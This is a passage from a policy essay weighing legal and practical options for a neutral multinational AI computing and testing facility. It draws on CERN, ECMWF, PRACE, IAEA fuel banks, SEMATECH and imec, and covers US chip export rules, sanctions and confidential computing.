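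Companies would find the arrangement less attractive because they would depend on their home governments for machine time, and a government might favour one company over others. At ECMWF, each state's representative decides how to divide the state's allocation among national projects, according to the centre's user documentation. Meteorological Technology International reported that researchers at any organisation in a member state can apply for special projects on the centre's Bologna machine. But the applications go through the head of the national weather service, and under the ECMWF Convention, the centre's cooperation agreements can give computing capacity only to members' public agencies.

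The members also have much less to hide from one another than AI companies do. They all want better forecasts, and in October 2025 the centre opened its entire real-time data catalogue to the public. The centre's fifty-year record is good evidence that states can share a large computer and divide its capacity by formula, but much weaker evidence that a treaty organisation can keep one user's secrets from another.

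The ECMWF protocol exempts goods that the centre strictly needs for its official work from member states' bans on imports and exports, whereas CERN's Protocol exempts goods only from taxes and charges. The ECMWF exemption would be especially useful for AI because several governments restrict the export of advanced chips, and a similar clause could prevent a member from blocking an upgrade. However, the most important restrictions are American, and the clause would not bind the United States unless it joined.

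A state that leaves ECMWF loses its rights to the centre's assets and must compensate the centre for any property lost on its territory. Under such terms, a departing host could have to pay for the entire machine. ECMWF also dissolves by default if withdrawals raise the other members' contributions by a fifth, unless the council votes to continue. In the invented facility, A's departure would raise the others' contributions by 67 per cent, B's by 33 per cent and C's by 25 per cent. Only D could leave without triggering the clause. A consortium of four is therefore fragile even with a good treaty, which is a strong reason to recruit more members early.

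### PRACE and European XFEL

PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, is an international nonprofit association under Belgian law. According to *PRACE*, a page by the Swedish university KTH, it had 26 member countries, each represented by an organisation, and provided supercomputing for science and industry. The association did not run the machines, which France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland supplied as "hosting members". Switzerland's machine was at CSCS in Lugano. PRACE shows that a nonprofit can coordinate access to several countries' computers, but not that it can keep a computing site physically secure.

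Companies can join a body like this. PRACE's *Statutes* (2023) admit both public and private bodies, and its council has sections for industry, science and computing centres. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank with the same legal form, has both governments and companies as members. Its *Statutes* (2026) place that form under Book 10 of Belgium's Companies and Associations Code.

The form is also easy to set up. JPI Oceans, a marine research partnership, signed its founding deed in November 2017 and gained legal personality in March 2018, according to its *Articles of Association* (2021).

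A nonprofit can also be easy to close. The *Statutes* of Laserlab-Europe, an association of laser laboratories, allow its general assembly to dissolve it at any time. When a Belgian nonprofit closes, its members generally can't divide its remaining property among themselves, whereas CERN and ECMWF would return any surplus to their member states in proportion to what they paid. This is another reason for states to lend their chips to the operator rather than give them away.

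PRACE's role changed without a treaty amendment. EuroHPC now buys the large machines, and PRACE concentrates on supporting their users. The change may have been sensible, but a member that joined the facility for guaranteed access to a machine would want more protection than an association's statutes give.

European XFEL, which runs an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a German limited company whose shareholders are mostly research bodies from the partner countries. A convention that the partner governments signed in 2009 protects its funding by committing them to provide the money, and it also sets the company's rules. The convention did not make the company an international organisation, so German law applies on the site and German courts can hear claims against it. DESY, the German national laboratory nearby, handles the day-to-day running of the accelerator that feeds the laser, so a laboratory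 in the host state does much of the operator's work even though the partners share ownership.

For the four states, a treaty-based operator would be better than a nonprofit alone because each government would have made a binding promise to the others. The treaty would not physically prevent state A's police from entering the facility.

### The Joint Undertaking

The Centre for Future Generations chose neither a treaty organisation nor a nonprofit for its European AI laboratory. It commissioned a legal comparison from The Good Lobby, a nonprofit, which examined CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, EuroHPC, the EU's research infrastructure consortia and Imec, a Belgian chip-research nonprofit. The Good Lobby preferred a Joint Undertaking, a type of research partnership, such as EuroHPC, that the EU creates under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

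The Centre wanted a body that could pay competitive salaries, develop commercial products, share the benefits among its backers, and take money from the EU, states and companies. The body also had to stay under public control, admit friendly non-EU countries as full members, and start quickly. A Joint Undertaking can do most of this. EuroHPC, for example, was working ten months after its formal proposal, while the Centre thought a treaty organisation would take far too long.

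These requirements fit a European laboratory that builds and licenses AI models, but they fit a neutral facility less well. Commercial products would put the operator in competition with its users, and the requirements don't include protecting users from the host state. A Joint Undertaking has the EU's immunities, so it would be safer from A's police than an ordinary nonprofit, but the EU writes its founding rules.

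Under the EuroHPC statutes published by the Council of the EU, a country outside the EU can apply to join only if it is associated with the EU's Horizon Europe or Digital Europe programme. It must also accept the statutes, contribute to administrative costs and explain how its national supercomputing strategy fits EuroHPC's objectives. These terms may suit Norway, but it is hard to imagine the United States or India joining a neutral facility under them.

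EuroHPC is not a complete precedent for the operator either, because national centres run its supercomputers. It has also struggled to hire. The Centre quotes the EU's auditors, who reported that EuroHPC added only 21 people in 2023, bringing its staff to 36. The hypothetical facility would need at least twice as many.

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who wrote the Science|Business article about the Commission's use of the CERN name, would want a treaty. They lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, which attributes CERN's success to six features: a treaty, independence, a scientific and a political delegate from each country, funding that can last for decades, a single large site, and researchers who take what they have learned back home. Hoos and Irgens compare this with the Commission's plans for supercomputers at several sites and research grants over the next few years.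 None of those plans gives the members a common institution to govern as equals.

Some of the CERN features that Hoos and Irgens admire are customs that the CERN Convention does not require. The Convention allows each state up to two delegates but does not require one of them to be a scientist. It also allows CERN to accept private gifts if the donor's conditions are compatible with CERN's purposes, although Hoos and Irgens describe CERN as only publicly funded. The founders of an AI facility would have to write scientist delegates and exclusively public funding into the treaty if they wanted to rely on them.

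Hoos and Irgens argue for a European research centre, not specifically for a neutral operator, but their case for independence applies even more strongly to a facility whose members include states outside the EU. A treaty organisation is a better choice than a Joint Undertaking for that wider membership, even if it takes longer to set up.

### Whether particle physics was a special case

A sceptic might accept all this but still doubt the comparison with CERN, arguing that its members share their results freely because discoveries like the Higgs boson have no commercial or military use. AI models are worth a great deal of money and can help with cyberattacks, so the sceptic would expect states and companies to keep their important work in their own facilities.

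According to Hoos and Irgens, CERN's twelve founding states wanted to understand nuclear physics and atomic technology, which in the early 1950s they thought essential to economic recovery and sovereignty. But they chose to collaborate on the part of nuclear research with the least immediate use. They excluded military work, did not pool their reactors or bomb designs, and let each state withhold information that it considered sensitive.

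The four states could make a similar choice. Interpretability research on open-weight models is probably the nearest equivalent to CERN's work. The objection has little force against that research, but more against tests of companies' unreleased models.

Weather forecasting shows that commercial value alone need not prevent cooperation. Airlines, energy traders and armed forces all use forecasts. To manage that commercial value, ECMWF's members gave the centre exclusive ownership of its products and gave themselves free licences to use its software and technical know-how for weather forecasting.

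Urenco is a more demanding test. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to develop gas centrifuges together, which can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. The company still operates, so states have managed to share a technology that was profitable and dangerous. But in the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Pakistan needed years to build working centrifuges from the designs, whereas someone who stole an AI model's weights could use them almost immediately on suitable hardware.

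### Whether inspectors should come first

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI consider a "CERN for AI" an appealing distraction. They argue that the main obstacle is enforcement, since governments could already forbid the most dangerous kinds of AI development if they had the political will and a way to check compliance. They want governments to agree on red lines now and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have called for a body of this kind.

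This argument is persuasive against a public laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies. Such a laboratory would probably arrive late, and it would give those companies no reason to slow down. Negotiating a treaty to create it would also use up diplomatic effort needed for a treaty on red lines.

The argument is weaker against a small facility for testing and verification. Inspectors would need somewhere to develop the verification methods that are not yet ready, and machines to run their tests on. The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, where it analyses samples its inspectors collect at nuclear sites.

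Nuclear governance also developed in a different order from the one proposed in the objection. The IAEA began work in 1957, three years after CERN, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose limits it now checks, opened for signature only in 1968. The agency had more than a decade to recruit staff and develop its safeguards before most states accepted broad inspections. A testing facility could give AI inspectors a similar start, as long as governments did not treat it as a substitute for binding rules.

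The inspectorate would face much the same choice of operator. Few states would let another country's research agency inspect their clusters, and a nonprofit would have no right to enter them. The IAEA is a treaty organisation whose inspectors have immunities and rights of access that states have agreed to by treaty. If the four states expect their facility to support inspections later, they have a good reason to make it a treaty organisation from the start.

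## Neutrality and credibility between states

A treaty can keep the host state's police out of the facility, but other members could still lose access to the cluster. The country that makes the chips might stop selling them, or a bank might refuse a member's contribution because that member is under sanctions. The members therefore need to define precisely what they mean by "neutral."

A facility is neutral if no member, user or host can turn it to its own advantage against the others. Neutrality differs from independence, which means the operator takes no instructions from outside. The Swiss centre CSCS is fairly independent of ministers, but if it ran the facility, it could still decide on its own to give Swiss researchers the best hours on the machine. An operator that had to ask a council of four states about every decision would have no independence but might be very neutral.

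An operator is credible if others expect it to keep its promises even when it would gain by breaking them, and they can be wrong about that. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. The CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company since 1970 and had rigged many of the machines, so it was credible for decades without being neutral. A new facility would more likely have the opposite problem, since it could keep every promise for years while its members had no way of knowing.

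### Five parts of neutrality

Members can test neutrality more easily if they divide it into parts.

| Part | What members should check | Weak point of the invented facility |
|---|---|---|
| Host law | Whose courts, police and ministers can give the operator orders | A's law covers the building |
| Chips and spare parts | Which governments can stop deliveries, repairs and software updates | The chips fall under US export rules |
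| Staff | Who hires the administrators, and which governments can put pressure on them | Most would probably live in A |
| Funding | Whether the facility survives if one member stops paying | A pays 40 per cent |
| Access to results | Whether every member gets what it paid for, even during a dispute | A's researchers are closest to the machine |

A facility that scores well on four parts is still vulnerable if it scores badly on the fifth, because a state that wants to misuse it needs only one weakness. The parts also need different remedies. A treaty can help a lot with host law but very little with spare parts, and a large bank reserve helps only with funding.

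### A disclosure order from the host

Suppose a court in state A orders the operator to hand over the logs of a company from state B, because A's police suspect that the company launched a cyberattack from the facility. Because the request is reasonable, it is a better test of neutrality than an obvious abuse would be.

A's research agency would comply, and under rules like ARIA's a minister might be able to get much of the same information without going to court. A nonprofit could appeal, but would have to comply if it lost. A treaty organisation with CERN's immunities could refuse, and A would then have to negotiate with the director-general and the other members.

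The treaty organisation clearly does best here from B's point of view. But it could let criminals use the facility as a shelter, so the treaty should oblige the organisation to help with genuine investigations, perhaps by letting an arbitrator choose which log entries the police may see.

States other than A could also issue such an order. The 2018 CLOUD Act lets American courts require US technology providers to produce data they control, wherever they store it. If the operator used an American company's cloud service to manage accounts and logs, a court could order that company to hand over those records despite the treaty. A neutral operator would have to run those systems itself.

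### A withdrawn chip licence

The United States controls exports of advanced chips through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS mainly regulated where the chips went until November 2026, when it also began to regulate who could use them remotely. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

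The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A B200 is rated at a little over twice an H100, so about 330 of the hypothetical facility's 10,000 accelerators would reach the threshold.

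The rule continues to apply after delivery. If the four states bought their chips without a licence and later let a Chinese company use 500 of them, the operator would need permission for chips it already had. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers using remote computing power to train models that then go to restricted companies. A joint model that every member could take home might therefore need a licence even if no Chinese company had ever logged in.

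The rule also makes confidentiality harder. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use if the data centre won't provide information about its customers. A treaty organisation that kept its list of users secret from every government could therefore find that nobody would sell it chips. Its members would probably have to let the operator tell suppliers who owns each user, while keeping the workloads private.

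These rules are hard to plan around because they keep changing. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The replacement may not last either, because a court might agree with BIS's earlier advice that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill in Congress on the apparent premise that it needed new powers.

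An agency has a slight advantage in getting a licence. BIS would deal with one government whose export controls it already knows, whereas a consortium's application would raise questions about every member. Neither operator could do much if the United States later withdrew the licence, unless the United States had joined the consortium and accepted a treaty ban on blocking exports.

If the cluster lost its licence, it would keep running but lose capacity as parts failed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faulty chips interrupted the work more than a hundred times in 54 days. The members could buy a few years' worth of spares at the start, perhaps a tenth more accelerators, but they would still need NVIDIA's software updates.

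The members could also buy from China. *China Plants The Flag* (aicentral, 2026) reports that Huawei has shown a cluster of 8,192 chips designed to work without US semiconductors. That is about as many chips as the hypothetical facility has, though not necessarily the same performance. But the members would then depend on China's government instead of the US government, and BIS warned in 2025 that using some of Huawei's AI chips could break US rules. A facility with both US and Chinese chips would be harder for either government to shut down, but also harder to run, because software written for one kind needs a good deal of work to perform well on the other.

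### Sanctions on a member

CERN had to decide how to respond after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Russia was an observer, not a member state, but its scientists had worked with CERN since Soviet times. About 1,000 people from Russian institutes took part before the war, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022. In December 2023 it decided to let CERN's five-year cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. The agreements renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice, so the council gave notice, and cooperation ended with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024. The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable" (World Nuclear News, *CERN's decision to end cooperation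 with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, 2024).

About 500 scientists stood to lose their place at CERN, while about 90 others could carry on because they had already moved to institutes outside Russia, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. CERN's council had excluded institutions rather than people of Russian nationality.

National bodies acted much faster than CERN. Germany's main research organisations called for a freeze on cooperation with Russian state institutions the day after the invasion of Ukraine. One day later, a German institute put its X-ray telescope, which flies on a Russian spacecraft, into safe mode. CERN took almost two weeks to adopt its first measure and 33 months to complete its response. Anyone who wanted a quick break with Russia would see this delay as a weakness, but a state worried about being excluded next would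 value the warning time.

The exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, near Moscow, is the most useful part of this case for choosing an operator. JINR is a treaty organisation with 16 member countries, and CERN kept its separate agreement with JINR because it counts as an international organisation. Several hundred of the scientists from Russia at CERN belonged to JINR. However, Meduza (2024) reports that each body lost its observer status at the other and that they cancelled their joint conferences. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that the restrictions of March 2022 stay in place.

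Two groups of physicists worked in the same country, but only the group employed by a treaty organisation kept its access. This is unusually direct evidence that legal form matters. The decision may also have put legal form ahead of substance, since Russia pays most of JINR's budget, and Physics Today describes the exception as controversial.

SESAME is a more hopeful precedent. It is a laboratory in Jordan that produces intense X-rays for research, and its members include Israel, Iran, Pakistan and the Palestinian Authority, several of which do not recognise one another. It was founded in 2004 under UNESCO's auspices, with a council modelled on CERN's, and opened in 2017. In 2010 assassins killed two Iranian physicists who had taken part in the project. Iran blamed Israel but remained a member, and both countries still belonged when they attacked each other directly in 2024.

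Sanctions disrupted SESAME's funding more than its membership. Iran had trouble paying its contributions for years because banks would not transfer the money, and the laboratory had to manage without it. SESAME also has few secrets to protect, so it is better evidence of whether hostile states can sit on one council than of whether they would load valuable models onto one machine.

If D came under sanctions in the hypothetical facility, A's agency would have to follow A's law and might have to close D's accounts the same day. A treaty organisation would keep D as a member until its council decided otherwise under the treaty's expulsion rule. D would lose that protection if A, B and C had all imposed the sanctions, because a council's neutrality depends on which states are on it. CERN's member states, for example, mostly agreed about Russia. The treaty could at least fix a notice period, let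 D remove its data, and hold D's contribution in a blocked account instead of declaring D in default.

### A company kept at home

A facility for testing AI models needs companies to submit their models, but a company's own government may tell it not to. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release under voluntary agreements, faced this problem in September 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of American organisations on 1 September and did not give it to the institute. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

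Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

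On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* treats this as a reversal by Washington. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's report that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal.

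The accounts describe a request, and none cites a legal order. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about three weeks before the request became public and gave the institute no explanation, so it is unclear whether the request was the cause. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. Narayan did not list all the models it was now testing. He was frank about how long the arrangement might last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

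The episode shows the strengths and weaknesses of a national agency. Britain, a close US ally, could solve its problem with a few weeks of lobbying, and A's agency might do the same. But a favour to A would not necessarily extend to staff from B, C and D. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that the US government put export controls on two earlier Anthropic models in June 2026, and that the company said it had to restrict access for foreign nationals.

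A treaty organisation would have no special friendship to rely on, and if the United States stayed out, the organisation would have no rights either. If the United States joined, the treaty could limit how long a member may hold a model back. The official's stated reason was that American agencies should go first, which is compatible with a promise that the facility will get the model within, say, thirty days. Members should also have to tell the council when they ask a company to stay away. Otherwise, an informal request is very hard to challenge, because the company can always describe its absence as its own decision.

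### Nuclear fuel

A few countries can enrich uranium, and any of them could cut off a customer for political reasons. States that buy reactor fuel have long worried about this, as states that buy chips do. Two reserves of low-enriched uranium exist to make a cutoff less of a threat. Russia runs one, and the IAEA owns the other.

| | Russian reserve | IAEA bank |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Angarsk, Siberia | Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan |
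| Owner of the uranium | Russian state | IAEA |
| Who stores it | A Russian state-controlled enrichment centre | A Kazakh state-controlled metal plant |
| Who paid | Russia | Donors, who gave about $150 million |
| Approval by the IAEA's board | November 2009 | December 2010 |
| Uranium in place | December 2010, 120 tonnes | Late 2019, 90 tonnes |
| Who decides on a release | The IAEA's director general, and Russia must then deliver | The IAEA's director general |

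Russia filled its uranium reserve at Angarsk in about a year, while the IAEA needed nearly nine years to fill its bank in Kazakhstan. For that time and money, the IAEA got legal title to the uranium. A country that had quarrelled with Russia could still expect supply from the Kazakhstan bank, but supply from Angarsk would depend on Russia keeping its promise to the IAEA when it might be tempted to break it.

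Even the bank depends on the large powers. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA had to sign transit agreements with Russia and China to move the uranium. No country is known to have drawn on either reserve. Their existence may deter suppliers from cutting off a customer, because a supplier gains little when the customer has another source, but neither reserve has been shown to supply fuel under pressure.

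Iran's stake in Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium in France for several countries, is a warning to minority investors. In the 1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion for the plant and acquired an indirect 10 per cent share, which entitled it to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution the new government stopped its payments and cancelled much of its nuclear programme. When it later asked for uranium, France refused. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991, and Iran got its loan back with interest but no enriched uranium. Iranian officials have used the case ever since to argue that their country must enrich its own uranium.

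D would hold 15 per cent of the invented facility, but Eurodif suggests that an ownership share may be worth no more than a refund if the host turns against the shareholder. A refund would be even less satisfactory for computing, because accelerators become obsolete within a few years. D would be better off if the operator sent out results continuously, because D would then lose only future work in a dispute.

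### Switzerland and Singapore

Switzerland is the obvious host. It already has CERN and much of the United Nations, and a 2007 law lets its government grant immunities to international bodies by agreement. CSCS has the technical experience. But Swiss neutrality mainly means staying out of wars and military alliances. It did not stop Switzerland from adopting the EU's sanctions against Russia four days after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known about the secret ownership of Crypto AG since 1993. Members should want inspection rights in Switzerland, as they would anywhere else.

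Swiss computing depends on American chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put Switzerland in a middle group of countries, with limits on the number of chips it could import, and Germany, France and Italy in a top group without limits. The November 2026 rule removes those groups and puts no special requirement on Switzerland, but the earlier plan shows that the United States does not automatically treat Switzerland as an ally.

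Singapore is on reasonable terms with both Washington and Beijing, and in 2025 it hosted a meeting at which researchers from both countries, among others, agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Its more immediate problem is getting chips. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exemption for recipients with a US headquarters or parent company, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. An American company could therefore equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than Singapore's own research agency or a treaty organisation could. This gives anyone building a neutral facility there an incentive to rely on an American company, which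 could make the facility less neutral.

Singapore also imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022, so a sanctioned member could count on little under either country's ordinary law. Switzerland looks like the better choice under present rules, mostly because of the chips. China might prefer Singapore, which would matter if it were going to join.

### The United States and China

At a White House summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start what Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

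On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The published accounts of the meeting do not describe a working session of the dialogue.

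Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly shown interest in a shared computing facility. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents but no technological cooperation. One of them, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. BIS released its rule on remote access two days before the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen began.

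China has shown more interest in international organisations. In July 2026 it and 28 other countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. No major Western democracy signed. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body for cooperation and governance, but does not mention shared computers. When China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue with Washington, it repeated that it wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This is some evidence that China would prefer a treaty organisation to another country's research agency, though it might well want that organisation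 to be in Shanghai.

### Both powers or the middle powers

A facility open to both the United States and China would be most valuable for verification. If the two ever agreed to limit certain training runs, each would want to have done its own tests of the monitoring equipment, on a machine the other did not control. The facility could probably do little else at first, because neither government would be likely to let its companies load their newest models in a building where the other's engineers worked.

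A small programme could start under the November rule. Chinese companies could have access to about 330 accelerators before the threshold applied, even if it counts all of those companies together. A model with a trillion weights fits in the memory of about a dozen B200s, so 330 would be plenty for testing open-weight models or running dummy workloads. Other US controls might still hinder this, and a larger programme would need American consent from the beginning.

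The alternative is a facility for middle powers, countries that have strong research and money to spend but come nowhere near the two leaders in chips or AI companies. The Paris Peace Forum's blueprint for pooling infrastructure proposes this kind of facility, and the 21 countries that called for mandatory testing in September would be obvious candidates to join. Such a group would find it easier to agree on security rules and could share more sensitive research. Suppliers would also have fewer concerns about who uses the facility.

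Members of a consortium that left out the United States and China would still depend on them. They would buy American chips, and the models most in need of testing would mostly belong to American companies, whose government could tell them not to take part. A group of states would have more bargaining power than Britain had alone, because together they are a large market for those companies. China would have little reason to accept the group's test results as neutral if most of its members were American allies.

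The members could write a charter that lets both powers join later, but a firm plan to admit Chinese companies could affect even the first order of chips, because the US rule covers computing power that a data centre "will provide" as well as what it already provides. The members might therefore negotiate the licence first and decide later whether to admit Chinese users.

The choice of operator also depends on who the members are. A few middle powers that trust one another might accept one member's research agency, with strong contractual protections, because they would mainly worry about outsiders. The United States and China would not accept each other's agencies, and a Swiss or Singaporean agency would face pressure from whichever power supplied its chips. A treaty organisation would face that pressure too, but both powers would have seats on its council and could see how it responded.

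## What competing companies would need before using it

Council seats would let governments watch one another, but they would do little to protect a company whose model is on the machines. If the three AI companies in the hypothetical facility each brought an unreleased model for testing, each would worry about the other two at least as much as about any government. Each would also lose little by staying away, because it has its own machines.

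### What a company would put at risk

Theft of the weights is the most obvious danger, but a thorough test also requires information about the company's methods. This may include how the company trained the model, which safeguards surround it and where its own staff found weaknesses. A tester who later joins a rival can take that knowledge along, and security searches can't detect it.

Rivals could also learn a company's plans from the cluster's schedule. If a company books 3,000 accelerators for cyberattack tests in March, its competitors can guess that it means to release a model in the spring.

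| Risk | National agency | Treaty organisation | Consortium nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Good protection from foreign spies, less from A's own | A cannot order staff to hand over a copy, but staff from many states are harder to vet | A's courts can order disclosure, and security expertise is harder to hire |
| Leaked methods | Staff may feel loyal to A's companies | Staff take no instructions from any state | Rivals may have seconded staff in the building |
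| Exposed plans | A's officials may see the schedule | Officials from several states may see it | Rivals may help to govern the operator |
| Liability | A's budget probably stands behind the agency | Immunity may steer victims towards the company | The operator may have too little money to pay |
| Use by regulators | A's ministers may be able to demand information | Files are protected, but some council members will also regulate AI | Regulators can use their ordinary powers |

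A company might overlook the risk of being sued for the operator's mistakes. If its model escaped during a test and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the company because a treaty organisation running the cluster would have immunity, even if the organisation's staff had carelessly left the network open. A treaty organisation would therefore have to promise to cover losses it causes, and carry insurance so that it could pay.

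American aviation has a good solution to the problem of regulators. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their own mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names before passing on the lessons. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. So a national research agency can be a trusted go-between if it is not the regulator and the regulator has agreed to limit how it uses the information. A's ministers would need to put a similar promise in law, because a power like the one in section 6 of the ARIA Act would otherwise undermine it.

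### What chip companies shared

Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987 because they were losing market share to Japanese competitors. It had its own factory in Austin, Texas, and only US-owned companies could join. Each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The US Defense Department added about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget, until 1996.

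SEMATECH's founders first planned to develop manufacturing processes together. But the companies with the best processes did not want to teach them to the others, so the consortium soon turned to the equipment makers that supplied them all. It paid for better machines, tested them and helped to set common standards. Members got early access to the results, though the equipment makers still needed to sell to everyone. The members did not share their chip designs or production recipes.

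*High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared SEMATECH's members with other US chipmakers and estimated that the consortium reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. This suggests that the companies had stopped paying separately for the same work. The estimate doesn't show that they made better chips. American firms regained the largest share of the world market in the early 1990s, but a trade agreement with Japan and Intel's success with microprocessors probably helped too. Three of the fourteen members left SEMATECH in the same period.

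Imec is closer to a neutral operator. The Flemish government founded it in Leuven in 1984, and it does research without selling chips of its own. Intel, Samsung and TSMC compete to make the most advanced chips, yet all three have paid to join its programmes. Most of its 2024 revenue of just over €1 billion came from contracts with companies, and the Flemish government also gives it a grant.

A company that joins an imec programme pays for access to imec's existing knowledge and then pays a yearly fee. It can send engineers to work in imec's clean rooms. Imec and the partners who worked on a common result own it jointly, and each can use it without asking the others. If a company commissions work on a problem of its own, it can own the results alone and keep them from the other partners. There seems to be no estimate of imec's effect as clear as Irwin and Klenow's for SEMATECH. The best evidence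 of its effect is that rivals have kept paying for more than thirty years, though some may pay mainly to avoid being left out.

AI companies could share test methods, secure data-centre designs and interpretability tools in the same way. This approach is much harder to apply to testing a rival's unreleased model, because the testers need the finished product, which Intel never had to share with Samsung in Leuven. A chipmaker that stole a rival's recipe would also need a factory worth billions and a lot of time to make the recipe work. Imec's programmes often concern technology years from production, whereas AI companies release new models every few months, so they have less research that is far enough from the market to share safely.

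### Running a model that the operator cannot read

Confidential computing lets a company run a program on someone else's computer without the administrator being able to read it. The processor sets aside a protected area that neither the operating system nor an administrator's account can read, and it encrypts data entering or leaving that area. The H100 was NVIDIA's first accelerator with this feature.

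A company would want proof that the protection was on before it sent a model. Remote attestation provides the proof in five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes a certificate that matches it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The company sends a random number, and the chip signs the fingerprint and the number together. The number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.
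4. The company checks the signature against the certificate, and the fingerprint against the software it expected.
5. If both match, the company sends the key that decrypts the weights, and only the protected area can use it.

Brundage described confidential computing as impractical for frontier systems because a full-sized model would not fit in the protected parts of the chips. The hardware has since improved, and in January 2026 NVIDIA introduced its Vera Rubin machines as its first to protect a workload across a whole rack, including the links between chips. That implies weaker protection in racks of the older GB200 superchips, which are the basis for the invented facility's costs. The members should therefore agree on security requirements before they order any hardware.

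The company would still have to trust the chipmaker, which writes the low-level software and controls the signing keys. Outsiders find that work hard to check. In 2025, researchers from IBM and Ohio State University had to piece together the design of NVIDIA's system from incomplete public information. States that worry about the US government would also have to trust an American company that must obey American law. The fingerprinting proposal described earlier is meant for parties that have no processor they both trust.

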